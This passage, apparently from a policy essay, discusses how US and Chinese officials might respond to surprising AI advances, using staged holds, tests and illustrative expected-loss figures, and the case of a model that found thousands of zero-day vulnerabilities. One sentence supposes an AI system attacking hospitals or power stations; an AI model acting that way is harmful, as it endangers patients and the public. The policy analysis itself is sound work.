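A government that wrote its rule after R1 might have watched for cheap models with published weights and missed a secret advance, a breakthrough in cyber ability, or a rival suddenly falling behind. The California bill shows how quickly even a carefully chosen number can go out of date.

For this reason, the procedure should define the steps more precisely than the events that trigger them. The first step is temporary and does little harm, so a few senior officials could have the power to start it after any surprise, even one that matches no listed trigger. But the harm from unnecessary holds would add up. If each does 1 unit of harm, ten in a year do 10, slightly more than one useful test is worth in the example.

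The procedure is also useless for an emergency that develops in hours, such as an AI system attacking hospitals or power stations. Officials would have to stop the attack before judging the rival's overall ability. Such emergencies need separate rules, like those for missile warnings.

### The same procedure in Beijing

To test the procedure from the rival's side, suppose a Chinese official had to decide how to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", meaning software flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them, by the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

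The first step would be easy. China could repair its systems faster and restrict access to the most sensitive ones, which would be useful even if the model proved less capable than it seemed. The second step would be nearly impossible, because Anthropic kept the weights private and did not release the model to the public. The official could read AISI's results, but those came from an American ally. The best independent evidence would be the flaws the model found. Once developers had fixed and published them, Chinese experts could check that they were real and judge how hard they had been to find. That would confirm the model's skill at finding flaws, but not how far ahead Anthropic was in anything else.

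The procedure therefore works less well for China than for the United States, which can download many Chinese models. Without a usable test, the official in the invented example would act at once, because the expected loss is 17 from acting and 18 from not acting. American secrecy protects American technology, but it also gives Beijing less reason to wait.

Each side also sees the other's precautions and may interpret them as hostile. Washington might regard a 90-day hold on chips as a cautious first step, while Beijing sees another attempt to contain China. Publishing an end date and a clear condition for lifting the hold would make it easier for Beijing to believe that the hold is a precaution, especially if Washington had let earlier holds expire. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. American officials could use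 it to explain why they imposed a hold and what evidence would lead them to lift it.
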